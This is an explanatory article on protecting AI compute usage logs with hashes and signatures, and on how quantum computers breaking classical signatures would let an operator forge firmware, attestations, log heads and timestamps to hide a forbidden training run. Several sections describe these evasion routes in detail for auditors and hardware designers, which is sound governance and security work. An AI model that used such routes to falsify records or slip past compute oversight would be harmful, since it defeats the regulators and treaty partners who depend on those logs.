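# Hash chains, Merkle trees and signed log heads in AI compute usage records under quantum attack

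## What a compute usage log must prove, and what it is built from

A compute usage log is an ordered list of records of what AI chips did, kept so that someone else can check it later. One record might list a particular chip as having run at 90 per cent of capacity between 00:10 and 00:20 on a given day. The owner of the chips, called the operator, usually holds the log. The party that checks it, called the auditor, could be a regulator enforcing a limit on the size of training runs, a foreign government that has signed a treaty with such a limit, or a private firm working for either.

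This arrangement gives the operator a reason to falsify the records, and the means, because its own machines write and store them. An operator that had carried out a forbidden training run would want the records to show that its chips were idle or answering customers' queries during those weeks. It might show one total to its own government and another to a treaty partner. The check may come years later, which leaves time to change old records. An intruder might also alter the log to make an honest operator look guilty.

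Hashes and digital signatures protect a compute usage log. Hashes link the records, so that changing one affects the rest. Signatures show who wrote the records, and help to show when they were written and whether everyone saw the same log. A large quantum computer would break the signatures in common use but not well-chosen hashes, so an auditor needs to know which of the log's guarantees depend on each tool.

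### Hashes, chains and trees

A hash function turns data of any length into a short, fixed-length value called a hash. The common function SHA-256 outputs 32 bytes, whether the input is one record or a year of them. The same input always gives the same hash, and changing one character gives an unrelated one. Some inputs must share a hash, because there are more possible inputs than outputs, but nobody can feasibly find two that do. In the formulas below, H(x, y) means the hash of x and y together, encoded so that the boundary between them is unambiguous.

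Take a log of four records from one chip, covering the first forty minutes after midnight. The chip is idle in record 1, busy in records 2 and 3, and idle again in record 4. A hash chain gives each record a value that also covers the value before it:

```
h_i = H(h_(i-1), record_i)
```

The operator starts from a fixed public value h_0, computes h_1 from h_0 and record 1, then h_2 from h_1 and record 2, and so on to h_4. The latest value is the log head, which represents the whole log at that moment. If the auditor writes down h_4 at 00:40 and the operator later edits record 2 to read "idle", the edit changes h_2, and therefore h_3 and h_4. When the auditor recomputes the chain from the edited records, the result no longer matches the h_4 written down earlier. Deleting record 3 or inserting an extra record also causes a mismatch.

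Chains are expensive to check in part. To convince the auditor about record 2 alone, the operator has to hand over h_1, record 2 and everything that comes after it. A Merkle tree avoids this by hashing in pairs, under the rule parent = H(left, right):

```
a = H(record_1)   b = H(record_2)   c = H(record_3)   d = H(record_4)
p = H(a, b)       q = H(c, d)
root = H(p, q)
```

The log head is now the root and the number of records, four. An inclusion proof shows that a record is included under a given root. For record 2, the proof is the hashes a and q. The auditor hashes record 2 to get b, combines a and b to get p, combines p and q, and compares the result with the root. If the two match, record 2 was in the log when the operator computed that root, and the auditor does not need to see any other record. Doubling the size of the log adds only one hash to the proof.

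The tree also allows a quick check, called a consistency proof, that the log has only grown. An auditor who checked the log at 00:20, when it had two records, holds p as the root. At 00:40 the operator supplies q, and the auditor checks that H(p, q) equals the new root. If it does, the first two records are still there, unaltered and in the same order.

Leaves and inner nodes of a Merkle tree need different prefixes before hashing, or a cheat could pass off an inner node as a record. A record such as "chip 42, idle" is also easy to guess, and anyone who sees its hash can test the guess. Adding a random value to each record before hashing prevents this.

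### Signatures and signed log heads

A plain hash contains no secret, so the operator that edited record 2 can quickly recompute h_2, h_3 and h_4 and present a log with no visible flaw. Only the old h_4 in the auditor's notebook reveals the edit. Hashes therefore do not remove the need for trust, but they let the auditor keep one 32-byte value and a count instead of the whole log. Anything outside the log that fixes a log head in this way is an anchor. It can be a copy that the auditor keeps, a notice in a newspaper or, most often, a digital signature.

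In a digital signature scheme, the signer keeps a private key secret and publishes a matching public key. The signer uses the private key to compute a signature on a message, and anyone with the public key can check that the signature matches the message. Nobody should be able to produce a valid signature without the private key. RSA and elliptic-curve schemes such as ECDSA and Ed25519 are the usual choices, and are called classical signatures here.

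The closest working model for a compute usage log is the transparency log, a public append-only list like those web browsers rely on to expose wrongly issued website certificates. *TrustFabric and Post-Quantum*, a post by a team that builds software for such logs, explains that the log's keeper arranges the entries in a Merkle tree and signs the root at regular intervals. Users then check inclusion and consistency against the signed log head. The operator of a compute usage log cannot later disown a head it has signed. Two signed heads with the same number of records but different roots are lasting evidence of cheating, since an honest log can never produce both.

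That evidence appears only if somebody sees both heads. An operator could present a split view by sending one signed head to the regulator and a different one to the treaty partner, and each version would look valid to its recipient. As a remedy, TrustFabric describes a witness, an independent party that checks that the log has only grown and then adds its own signature, a witness cosignature, to the log head. An auditor who requires cosignatures from witnesses that the operator does not control has good reason to think that others saw the same log. But a cosignature is also a signature, so anyone who can forge it can fake a witness's approval of any head.

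### The guarantees an auditor wants

The table takes the auditor's wishes one at a time and marks which of them plain hashes can ever satisfy.

| Guarantee | Can hashes alone give it? | What else it takes |
|---|---|---|
| No record altered | Yes, under a log head the auditor already trusts | An anchor for that head |
| No record removed from the middle | Yes, on the same condition | An anchor for that head |
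| No record inserted | Yes, on the same condition | An anchor for that head |
| No record cut from the end | Only back to the newest head the auditor trusts | Frequent heads and a known schedule of records |
| One version for everyone | No | People who compare heads, or witnesses who do it for them |
| The right time | No, only the order | Something outside the log with a date on it |
| The right chip as author | No | A secret that only that chip holds |
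| A true record in the first place | No | Honest measurement inside the chip, or physical inspection |

A hash chain alone does not reveal whether the operator has cut records from the end. If the operator hands over records 1 and 2 with h_2 and claims that the log stopped there, every hash checks out. To detect the cut, the auditor needs either the later head or a reason to expect more records, such as a fixed schedule. If a chip must produce one record every ten minutes, missing records leave a visible gap, provided that the auditor knows the chip exists.

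A chain shows that the operator computed h_4 after h_3, but not when. Its hashes can't be used to distinguish a log that grew over a year from one that somebody made up in an afternoon with a year's worth of false dates. An anchor with a reliable date rules out the possibility that the records it covers were fabricated after that date.

Signatures also cannot provide the last guarantee, that the record is true. If the operator has tampered with a chip's firmware so that it reports idle time during a training run, the chip will sign the false record with its genuine key, and the log will store it unchanged. Cryptography can establish what a record said and who signed it, but verifying that it was true depends on the hardware and on inspections.

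### A running example with 10,000 chips

A data centre with 10,000 chips, each writing one record every ten minutes, produces 144 records per chip and 1.44 million records in total each day. In this example, the operator puts them in a single Merkle tree and publishes one log head a minute, or 1,440 a day. If the chips report at staggered times, each new head covers about 1,000 new records.

After one day, the log holds 1.44 million records. That is between 2^20 (about 1.05 million) and 2^21 (about 2.1 million), so an inclusion proof needs at most 21 hashes, or 672 bytes at 32 bytes per hash. In a plain hash chain, proving the day's first record would require data for every later record, about 46 megabytes even if the chain covered only the records' hashes. The tree's advantage grows with time. After a year, the log holds 525.6 million records, but a proof needs at most 29 hashes, or 928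 bytes.

Log heads are small enough for an auditor to keep them all. At one head a minute, a year produces 525,600 roots, or about 17 megabytes. An auditor who received each root as it appeared, over a channel nobody could tamper with, could check any record from that year using only hashes. Auditors who arrive later, or who have to use someone else's copy, depend on signatures.

### Why Shor's algorithm breaks signatures and not hashes

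An elliptic-curve private key is a secret whole number d. The public key is a point Q on the curve, which the signer gets by adding a fixed public point G to itself d times, written Q = [d]G. Computing Q from d is quick, but the best known method for recovering d from Q on an ordinary computer takes around 2^128 steps for a 256-bit curve. The quantum algorithm that Peter Shor published in 1994 avoids that work by exploiting a repeating pattern. *How Small Can a Single Shor Run Be?* (Guang, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) describes a form of the algorithm in which the machine computes the point [a]G − [b]Q for an enormous number of pairs (a, b) in superposition. That point equals [a − bd]G, so it stays the same whenever a goes up by d and b goes up by 1, a pattern that depends on d. The quantum Fourier transform extracts the pattern, and an ordinary computer works out d from the measurements.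 RSA can be broken in a similar way, since factoring a number also reduces to finding a repetition. A hash function like SHA-256 mixes its input through many rounds of bit operations and has no known pattern of this kind. A quantum computer can attack it only with Grover's algorithm, a general search method with a much smaller speed-up, which according to TrustFabric still leaves a 256-bit hash with 128 bits of security.

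### The threat to classical signatures in December 2026

No public quantum computer can yet run this attack at full size. Estimates of how large a machine it would take fell quickly during 2026. Researchers distinguish physical qubits, the hardware units, from logical qubits, the error-corrected units made of many physical ones. They measure the length of a computation in Toffoli gates, a basic operation that takes a lot of resources. Most estimates are for attacks on secp256k1, the 256-bit curve used for Bitcoin signatures.

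*Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* (Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues, 2026), published in March by a group largely from Google, estimates that an attack on elliptic curve cryptography needs at most 1,200 logical qubits and 90 million Toffoli gates. Its physical-qubit count is nearly twenty times lower than earlier estimates. The group withheld the circuits and published a zero-knowledge proof, which lets others verify the figures without learning the method. According to *Brief introduction to post-quantum cryptography in industrial applications* (2026), an independent, openly published construction that needs similar resources for the main arithmetic step followed in June, only three months later.

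Other groups tried to reduce the size of the machine needed. *Shor's algorithm is possible with as few as 10,000 reconfigurable atomic qubits* (Cain, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses denser error-correcting codes that suit atoms held in movable light traps. In September, the quantum computing company IonQ published an estimate for its own trapped-ion design. *Shor's algorithm compiled on cat qubits* (Pappalardo, Goudarzi and colleagues, 2026) uses a type of superconducting qubit whose hardware suppresses one of the two kinds of error.

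| Estimate | Hardware | Physical qubits | Time to find one key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Babbush and colleagues, March | Superconducting | Under 500,000 | Minutes |
| Cain and colleagues, March | Neutral atoms | About 10,000 to 26,000 | About 10 days at the fastest |
| IonQ, September | Trapped ions | 19,397 | 25.7 days per attempt |
| Pappalardo and colleagues, October | Superconducting cat qubits | 29,588 | About 1 hour |

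The small numbers depend on hardware that nobody has built. Pappalardo and colleagues assume that the suppressed kind of error never occurs during the computation. Even their much smaller benchmark problem would need qubits that go about two months without such an error, far longer than anyone has measured. They describe their elliptic-curve figure as a rough upper bound because they reused circuits designed for RSA. Cain and colleagues assume an error-correction cycle of one millisecond, but recent experiments on smaller systems took several milliseconds.

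In the newest estimate, dated 25 November, Guang and colleagues address a different obstacle. A single logical error spoils a long quantum computation, so the longest unbroken run sets the quality that the machine must reach. They start from a design with 1,457 logical qubits and 39.3 million Toffoli gates and split the attack into 102 shorter runs, each of 1,246 logical qubits and 11.9 million Toffoli gates. This makes the largest run 3.87 times smaller, measured as qubits times gates, but takes 8.79 times as much work in total. In simulation the method recovered the key in all 563 trials. Splitting alone can shrink the largest run by a factor of at most 1.86 within their budget. The rest of the gain comes from more efficient arithmetic, part of which uses symmetries of secp256k1 that the curves behind P-256 and Ed25519 signatures lack. Logs tend to use those two signature types, so the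 result applies to them only in part.

Existing machines are far smaller. In March, Cain and colleagues wrote that the most advanced processors had at most a few hundred physical qubits. Experimenters had already trapped more than 6,000 atoms in one array but had not yet computed with them. IonQ says it will produce a 10,000-qubit system in 2027 and expects machines of the size it estimated around 2028. These dates are the plans of a company that sells quantum computers, so they deserve more caution than its gate counts.

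Whether a quantum computer takes minutes or weeks to break a key matters less for a usage log than for a payment. Babbush and colleagues distinguish fast machines, which could forge a cryptocurrency transaction while it waits for confirmation, from slow ones, which could only attack keys that have been public for a long time. The public key used to verify a log's signatures is published by design and may stay in use for years. An attacker who breaks it in 26 days can then forge any number of log heads with any dates.

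Large organisations have set their timetables accordingly. Google aims to finish moving to post-quantum cryptography (schemes designed to resist quantum computers) in 2029, and TrustFabric reports similar commitments from the internet company Cloudflare and the certificate issuer Let's Encrypt. Google's *Keeping HTTPS Connections Safe in Chrome* (2026) sets out a plan for an earlier step, in which the browser will stop trusting certificate authorities' ECDSA P-256 keys on 15 March 2027. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) wants the highest-priority systems to move by the end of 2030.

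Reports disagree about the deadline for US federal agencies to finish moving to quantum-resistant cryptography. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that an executive order of June 2026 gives agencies until 2035, but requires the most important systems to switch by 2030 for key exchange and 2031 for digital signatures. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) reports that the order moved the overall deadline from 2035 to 2030. Under either deadline, a log that starts today and must stand up to an audit in ten years will still be needed after agencies are due to stop relying on classical signatures.

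A second source of doubt appeared on 2 December 2026, when the NSA, the US signals intelligence agency, and two other federal offices announced that American AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting the security of some cryptography now in use. The agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat" to it and did not name the algorithms. Paoletto, in *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat*, reports that eight large technology companies backed the call for a faster migration. On the same day the NSA told operators of national security systems to remove several unapproved encryption methods. This guidance does not reveal what the companies found because, as Matishak and Martin point out, it does not describe any of those methods as broken or weakened.

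On 3 December, Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of the UK's NCSC, told reporters that the discovery was new and valid. He also said it was separate from the results on post-quantum schemes that the AI company Anthropic had published that week (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*). He would not identify the algorithms or say whether the attack needs a quantum computer, but he expected it to remain out of criminals' reach. The US standards body NIST (2026) said the same day that it had assessed Anthropic's results and remained confident in its post-quantum standards, and it urged organisations to move to them faster.

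An auditor therefore cannot tell from the public record whether a particular usage log's signatures use one of the affected schemes. The episode also matters for dating the break, the point when someone can first forge classical signatures, whether or not others know. Governments learned of this discovery through private disclosures and classified channels, while the public heard only that it existed. The first party able to forge a log head may be a state, possibly one with its own chips to hide, and it would have strong reason to keep that ability secret.

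## Finding every signature a usage log depends on

The first party able to forge signatures may keep that secret, so an auditor needs to know in advance which signatures a usage log relies on. The signature on the log head is the last of many. Suppose chip 42 in the 10,000-chip data centre writes a record for 00:10 to 00:20. An auditor who accepts it relies on the chip maker's signature on the firmware, the chip's own key and the certificates behind it, and usually on signatures from a server, a log keeper, several witnesses and a timestamping service.

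How far back a forgery can affect the records depends on when someone checks the signature. A chip checks its firmware's signature at start-up, and a server checks who is sending a record when the record arrives. Breaking those signatures in 2030 does not change what the chip ran or what the server received in 2027. But an auditor may check the signature on a record or a log head years after its date. Once the signatures can be forged, the auditor cannot tell a genuine one from 2027 from one made in 2031 and backdated, so signatures no longer support old records either, unless the auditor has another anchor for them.

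### From the chip to the log head

Firmware is the low-level software that runs a chip, and in most proposals it also writes the usage records. NVIDIA publishes few details of how its H100 AI chip starts up, so Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2026) pieced the process together in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* by intercepting traffic between the driver and the chip. Read-only code checks the firmware of a small security processor, which starts first. The driver on the host machine then puts the firmware for the chip's control processor into ordinary memory and sends the security processor the firmware's address, along with hashes, public keys and signatures. The security processor runs the first piece of this firmware only if NVIDIA's signature on it is valid, and that piece checks the next. An operator who could forge NVIDIA's signature could therefore replace the control firmware through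 the driver, without opening the chip's package.

The chip's identity comes next. NVIDIA burns a unique device identity key into each H100 during manufacture. At start-up the chip mixes its built-in secret with hashes of some of its firmware to derive a second key, the attestation key, and uses it to sign reports on its own state. A chain of five certificates connects this key to NVIDIA:

```
root -> model -> provisioner -> device identity -> attestation -> signed report
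```

A report holds 64 measurements, each containing the hash of a component such as firmware or a configuration. The checking software compares them with reference values in files that NVIDIA signs under a separate certificate chain. It also queries an NVIDIA service to check whether any certificate has been revoked, and that service signs its replies too.

A forger can attack this chain at any level. The attestation key of chip 42 gives a forger control over only that chip's reports, but the root key lets them issue certificates for chips that do not exist and fill a log with 10,000 imaginary processors that are always idle. At 25.7 days per attempt, IonQ's estimate for a 256-bit curve, a single machine would need about 700 years to recover 10,000 chip keys, but only one successful attack to recover the root key. Gu and colleagues note that the checking software uses its own copy of the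 root certificate so that a compromised driver cannot substitute a false one, but this does not help against someone who can sign with the real root key.

The chip can sign each record or one hash that covers a batch, and it may delegate the signing to a temporary key. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, describe a system from the company EQTY Lab in which the hardware keys of the processor and the AI chip sign a list of the software loaded at the start, together with a session key. The session key then signs any code or data that arrives later. An attacker who can forge the hardware keys' signatures can introduce their own session key and use it to sign records in chip 42's name for any date. An auditor can still verify an old record if they hold a log head that covers both the record and its signature and dates from before signatures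 could be forged. Designers should therefore hash each record together with its signature.

The record then travels to the log. *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* (2026) describes attested TLS, which combines a chip or processor's signed report with the protocol that secures web connections, so the other party knows what software it is connected to. An attacker who can forge the signatures could pose as the log server and collect records that never reach the real log, or pose as the chip and submit false ones. This impersonation doesn't affect records that have already arrived, but an attacker who stored the encrypted traffic may be able to read them if the key exchange was also vulnerable to quantum attack. The channel may need changing before the rest of the log does. Matishak and Martin report that the NSA's December guidance on unapproved encryption covers some methods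 widely used to secure websites.

The last three signatures apply to the log as a whole. A forger who has the log keeper's key can sign a head for an altered history, and one who also has the witnesses' keys can add their approval. A timestamping service signs a hash together with a date, so a forger who recovers its key can make a log written last week appear several years old. An auditor may check all three signatures long after the event, so a forger can forge them for old records as well as new ones.

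### Shavit's weight snapshots

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) sets out the scheme that later proposals build on. The scheme records what a chip was training instead of how busy it was. At random moments, the firmware briefly freezes the chip and copies the part of its memory that holds the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. The host machine stores this copy, w, under the operator's control. The firmware computes the copy's hash, h = H(w), and keeps only h for the auditor.

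Months later the auditor asks for the weights that match h, along with the training data, settings and intermediate weights that show how the operator produced them. The operator cannot submit a harmless model's weights instead, because it cannot find a second set with the same hash. The snapshots must occur at random times, since an operator who knew the schedule could swap in other weights just beforehand.

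This part of the scheme uses only hashes, so it survives the break. The auditor still needs to know that h came from the right chip, and Shavit offers two ways to store h.

The firmware can store h on the chip, in permanent memory that nothing else can write to. This suits a data centre with no connection to the outside world. The auditor reads the hashes by inspecting a random sample of chips, and Shavit's formula gives the size of the sample. Rearranged to show the total number of inspections over the course of a forbidden training run, it is:

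```
n = ln(1 - p) / ln(1 - x*y)        y = 1 - e^(-f*m)
```

Here p is the desired probability of catching the run, x is the share of the operator's chips that took part, and y is the chance that a participating chip saved at least one snapshot in the last m days, at an average of f snapshots a day. Shavit's example uses p = 0.9, f = 0.1 and m = 30, which makes y about 0.95. A run of 9.9 × 10^24 operations would occupy about 314 H100s for a year at full speed, so x is 0.0314 in the data centre with 10,000 chips, and n is about 76, or just over six inspections a month. The calculation counts only operations beyond the permitted size, because snapshots taken before the run passes that limit can't prove a violation.

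Alternatively, the chip can sign h with its private key and send it to a server that the auditor trusts. The chip must then pause until the server acknowledges receipt. This gives the auditor its own copy of every hash, so it does not need to visit the chip to read them. But the pause is useful only if the chip can distinguish a real acknowledgement from a fake one, which normally requires a signature from the server or a secret key shared by the chip and the server.

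| Signature | Hash kept on the chip | Hash sent to a server |
|---|---|---|
| Chip maker's, on the firmware | Needed | Needed |
| Chip's, on a report of which firmware it is running | Needed between inspections | Needed |
| Chip's, on the hash h | Not needed | Needed |
| Server's, on the acknowledgement | Not needed | Needed, unless they share a secret key |

The second row comes from a problem Shavit raises in a footnote. An operator might run old firmware without logging for months, then install the proper version shortly before an inspection. To prevent this, chips may have to report remotely, at an earlier date, that they have updated. The chip therefore still needs a key, even though storing the hash on it removes the signature on h. Shavit also considers a stricter variant in which a trusted server checks and signs the operator's training code before the firmware will run it. This adds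 another signature.

After the break, an operator could cheat the server scheme without tampering with the chip. The operator would intercept the signed hash h as it leaves the chip, send the server the hash of some harmless weights under a forged chip signature, and return a forged acknowledgement to the chip. The chip would keep running genuine firmware, but the log would be false. Hashes that reached the server before the break would remain good evidence, because the server keeps its own copy, which forged signatures can't alter.

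### Usage records in the FlexHEG reports

Petrie and Aarne's own proposal is the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG. It places a small, openly designed "guarantee processor" next to the AI chip, inside an enclosure that reveals or responds to tampering. One option is to keep hashes of memory snapshots in this hardware, as Shavit suggests. The report's most detailed design instead counts the operations that went into a result:

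1. Each AI chip restarts to clear its memory. Its guarantee processor then creates a new session number and sets a counter to zero.
2. The counter rises with the operations that the chip performs.
3. When the chip sends data to another chip, its guarantee processor first sends a list of every counter it knows.
4. The receiving processor merges the two lists and keeps the higher value for each chip.

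The separate counters prevent double counting. If chip A performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to chip B, which performs 1,000 more and sends it back, a single running total at A would count A's 2,000 twice and reach 5,000. The list records 2,000 for A and 1,000 for B, which correctly total 3,000. A list covering a million sources takes about 30 megabytes.

When a result leaves the cluster, it can carry the list in a signed certificate. Someone who can forge that signature can attach any total to any model, including one trained years earlier.

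The counters are also vulnerable as they travel between chips. Each guarantee processor protects its outgoing data with a symmetric session key, which it sends to the receivers encrypted under their public keys. The symmetric cipher, AES-256, can withstand a quantum computer. But if the public keys are RSA or elliptic-curve keys, an attacker with a quantum computer can recover the session key and lower the counters in transit. This attack breaks encryption rather than a signature, and it works only on new data, because decrypting old traffic does not let an attacker change a list that the receiver has already merged.

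A usage log can also depend on an auditor's dated statements. A developer could hide earlier training by bringing its results back in as "outside data" and restarting the count from zero. To prevent this, Petrie and Aarne suggest hashing all outside data and accepting it only if an auditor has inspected it or can state that the same hash existed some months earlier. With a limit of 10^26 operations per run and a three-month wait, reaching 10^27 would take ten restarts and at least 30 months. Someone who can forge the auditor's dated statement can skip the wait.

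The device hashes new firmware for the guarantee processor with SHA-256 and installs it only if k of the n authorised parties have signed that hash. Requiring k signatures stops one dishonest party from changing the rules alone, but it offers little protection against a quantum computer, because the attacker only has to recover k keys instead of one. Petrie and Aarne recommend quantum-resistant signatures for updates, and ideally for the certificates that the processor signs.

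### The TPM register and its signed quote

The closest mechanism already in wide use is the Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security component found in most modern PCs and servers. It records which software a machine loaded at start-up. TianoCore's *TCG Trusted Boot Chain in EDK II*, a guide to open-source PC firmware, gives the rule by which one of its registers changes:

```
new value = H(old value, H(data))
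```

The machine uses a register to keep a hash chain over the firmware, boot program and operating system it loads. Software can add to the chain but cannot set the register to a value of its choice. The register holds only the chain's latest value, so the machine keeps a separate event log listing what it measured.

To report the result to someone else, the TPM produces a "quote". It hashes the values of the chosen registers, then uses an attestation key to sign that hash together with extra data from whoever asked for the quote. An auditor who supplies a fresh random number as the extra data can tell a new quote from an old one. *TPM2 Quote* explains that the quote does not include the register values themselves. The auditor receives those unsigned, along with the event log. The auditor recomputes the register values from the log, checks that they match the ones received, and then checks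 that their hash matches the signed one.

The hashes prove that the event log matches the register values, and the signature shows that those values came from a real TPM in answer to this request. An operator who can forge the signature can invent an event log, compute its register values and sign a quote for them, and every hash will match. Quotes that the auditor received and stored before signatures could be forged are still useful, because the hash in each one fixes the event log of that time even if the signature no longer proves anything.

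A machine could add its AI usage records to a TPM register in the same way, and each quote would then serve as a signed log head. Restarting the machine resets the registers used for start-up measurements, so an operator could begin the log again and leave out records they wanted to hide. To catch this, the auditor would need a quote from before the restart. The TPM also cannot check whether the records it receives are true.

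The Trusted Computing Group's *PC Client Platform TPM Profile Specification for TPM 2.0* (2025), a draft of the industry standard, notes in its change history that an earlier version required support for 3,072-bit RSA keys. Longer RSA keys are a sensible precaution against attacks by ordinary computers, but they make an attack using Shor's algorithm only modestly harder.

### What current AI chips lack

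AI chips have many of these signatures but no usage log for them to protect. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Monfared, Ganji and colleagues, 2026) states that even the H100 has no built-in sealed logging, meaning records that the machine's owner cannot alter unnoticed. The H100 has counters that measure activity, but someone with full control of the host machine can reset, forge or suppress them. The firmware is closed, so outsiders cannot easily confirm how it treats the counters.

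The H100's confidential computing mode hides a customer's data from the machine's owner, proves the chip's identity and encrypts its traffic. But NVIDIA turns the performance counters off in full confidential mode because they could reveal what a customer is doing, according to *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025). The same applies to Blackwell, the generation after the H100's Hopper design. A separate development mode makes the counters available again. An auditor who wanted both full confidentiality and a count of operations would therefore need NVIDIA to change the design.

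Newer chips appear to have the same gap. NVIDIA describes attestation on Blackwell as typically a one-time event at start-up, so it shows the chip's state when it began work but not afterwards. NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* advertises rack-wide encryption and proof of each device's identity for Vera Rubin, the generation after Blackwell. In a June talk, two NVIDIA engineers, Nertney and Gilson (2026), listed binding separate components into one trusted system as an open problem. Without that binding, attackers might relay an answer from a different device or substitute one part for another. In a usage log, that could mean a genuine idle chip answering in place of a busy one.

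NVIDIA offers usage monitoring as a separate service called Fleet Intelligence. Converge Digest's *NVIDIA’s New GPU Fleet Intelligence Platform* (2026) reports that the service became generally available in May 2026 and covers Hopper, Blackwell and Vera Rubin systems. A program on the host machine sends the readings to NVIDIA's cloud, which gives NVIDIA a copy that the operator cannot easily rewrite later. When it first announced the software, NVIDIA described it as opt-in and installed by the customer. An operator could therefore leave the program off some machines, or could feed it false readings.

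Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, rates on-chip metering as still requiring research and development. Adapting existing counters would be cheapest, but Ansari considers this the weakest option against a determined operator because the counters were built for debugging and software can reach them through the firmware. Ansari cites an earlier estimate that development would take leading chip firms 18 months to four years, and that the chips would take four more years to become widespread. A log built to that timetable could easily start after quantum computers can break current signatures, which is a good reason to choose its signature schemes now.

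### Why forged firmware defeats the log from then on

If forged firmware on a chip records a training run as idle time, the chip signs the false record with its genuine key and the hashes preserve it. Witnesses do not detect this, because they check only that the log has grown without changes to earlier entries. Post-quantum signatures on the record and the log head would not help, because those signatures would also be genuine.

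The chip maker holds the signing key, so it can already make chips accept firmware that disables logging. Shavit warns that a chip maker might collude with an operator to do this. Anyone with a quantum computer that can break the signature scheme would have the same power. Rollback protection, which makes a chip refuse firmware with an old version number, would not stop a forger, who can choose the version number.

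Attestation can reveal forged firmware only if the chip measures that firmware and the operator can't forge the attestation signatures. The auditor takes the firmware's hash from a signed report and compares it with NVIDIA's reference value, which comes from a signed file. The hash of forged firmware will not match, but if the signatures are classical, the operator can forge a report that lists the approved hashes instead.

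Forged signatures also make physical inspection less effective. Shavit accepts that someone with unlimited access to a chip can defeat its signature checks, but argues that most such attacks leave physical damage that an inspector could find. A forged signature leaves no damage, so the operator could load the false firmware, finish the training run and restore the genuine version before the inspector arrives.

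Records from before the forgery are safe only once their hashes have left the chip. In Shavit's first scheme, only firmware can write to the chip memory that holds the hashes, but forged firmware has the same access and can erase or replace any hashes that no inspector has yet read. The auditor can limit the loss by collecting hashes often. A monotonic hardware counter, which can only go up, would also reveal missing snapshots if the circuit itself, and not the firmware, advanced it at each snapshot. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) includes monotonic counters among the components for such systems.

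Replacing the firmware signature is harder than replacing the others because read-only code, which nobody can change after manufacture, performs the first check. If that code accepts only a classical signature, no software update can make the chip reject forged firmware, and it stays vulnerable for as long as it is in use. Auditors will need evidence from outside such chips, such as power readings or network taps, to show that a chip logged as idle was working.

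The table covers the case where all signatures are classical. "Old" records are those from before the break. Old records that the table lists as affected without further comment are still safe if the auditor holds a trusted log head from before the break that covers both the record and the signature in question.

| Signature | Guarantee lost if someone can forge it | Records affected |
|---|---|---|
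| Chip maker's, on firmware | Honest measurement inside the chip | New ones, and old ones that exist only in the chip's memory |
| Chip maker's, on reference values | Detection of altered firmware | New ones |
| Chip maker's, on chip certificates | That the chip exists and is genuine | Old and new |
| Chip's, on reports of its own state | That the chip was running approved firmware | Old and new |
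| Chip's, on a record or batch | The right chip as author | Old and new |
| Chip's or server's, in the submission channel | Delivery of every record, unchanged, to the real log | New ones |
| Log keeper's, on a log head | A fixed history that the keeper cannot disown | Old and new |
| Witnesses', on a log head | One version for everyone | Old and new |
| Timestamping service's, on a hash | The right time | Old and new |

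## Choosing a hash that survives quantum attack

If signatures can be forged, old records are safe only if a trusted log head covers them, and that protection fails if someone can change a record without changing the head. The operator is in the best position to do this because it handles the data that goes into each record. It can prepare two versions of a record in advance and vary unimportant details in both until a variant of one has the same hash as a variant of the other. For example, one version might list chip 42 as idle and the other might list it as answering customers' queries. The operator logs the first and keeps the second. If an inspector later finds power readings that show the chip was working, the operator can produce the second version, which matches the same log head.

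A log needs a collision-resistant hash, which means nobody can feasibly find a collision, two different inputs with the same hash. An intruder who wants to frame an honest operator must instead find a second preimage, a different record with the same hash as an existing one. With an ideal 256-bit hash, finding a second preimage takes about 2^256 attempts on an ordinary computer. Finding a collision takes only about 2^128, because the attacker can compare every output with every other, and 2^128 outputs make roughly 2^255 pairs.

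### Why an altered record forces a collision

Suppose the operator has two different logs of four records that both end in the same chain value h_4. Kao (2025), in *Post-Quantum-Resilient Audit Evidence for Long-Lived Regulated Systems*, gives a procedure that turns such a pair into a collision:

1. Compare the inputs to the last step, h_3 and record 4, in the two logs. If they differ, they are two inputs with the same hash, which is a collision.
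2. If they match, h_3 is the same in both logs. Compare h_2 and record 3 in the same way.
3. Continue backwards. The logs differ somewhere, so the comparison must reach a step with different inputs and the same output.

Anyone who can alter a hash chain without changing its head can derive a collision in the hash function from the original and altered chains, without guessing.

For a Merkle tree, the comparison starts at the root. If two trees of the same size have the same root but different pairs of hashes beneath it, those pairs are a collision. If the pairs match, the comparison moves down the branch that leads to the altered record. This takes at most 30 comparisons in the running example's log of 525.6 million records.

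Chains of different lengths need more care. Suppose a log of two records and a log of four end in the same value. Walking back through both, the operator might find no difference until the shorter log reaches its start, the fixed public value h_0. The longer log would then contain a step whose output equals h_0. The input to that step is a preimage, an input that gives a hash chosen in advance, rather than half of a collision. Finding a preimage is also infeasible, but the simplest remedy is to number the records. The last records of the two logs are then numbered 2 and 4, so the first comparison yields a collision.

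### Grover's algorithm and preimages

Grover's algorithm is the quantum attack for finding preimages. Starting with all candidate inputs in superposition, the quantum computer evaluates the hash on all of them together and marks those that give the desired value. It then makes the marked inputs slightly more likely to appear on measurement. For a 256-bit hash, it must repeat these two steps about 2^128 times before a measurement is likely to give a preimage.

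Each round needs an error-corrected quantum circuit for the hash. Amy, Di Matteo and colleagues (2016) designed one for SHA-256 in *Estimating the cost of generic quantum pre-image attacks on SHA-2 and SHA-3*. The attack would use about 6,200 logical qubits for 2^153.8 error-correction cycles, which would take about 6 × 10^31 years at 100 nanoseconds per cycle. They estimate the total work as equal to 2^166.4 ordinary hash computations, counting one cycle on one logical qubit as one computation, an equivalence they call arbitrary. That is 275 billion times the number of rounds. Better error correction would lower the total, but removing all of the overhead would still leave 2^128 rounds.

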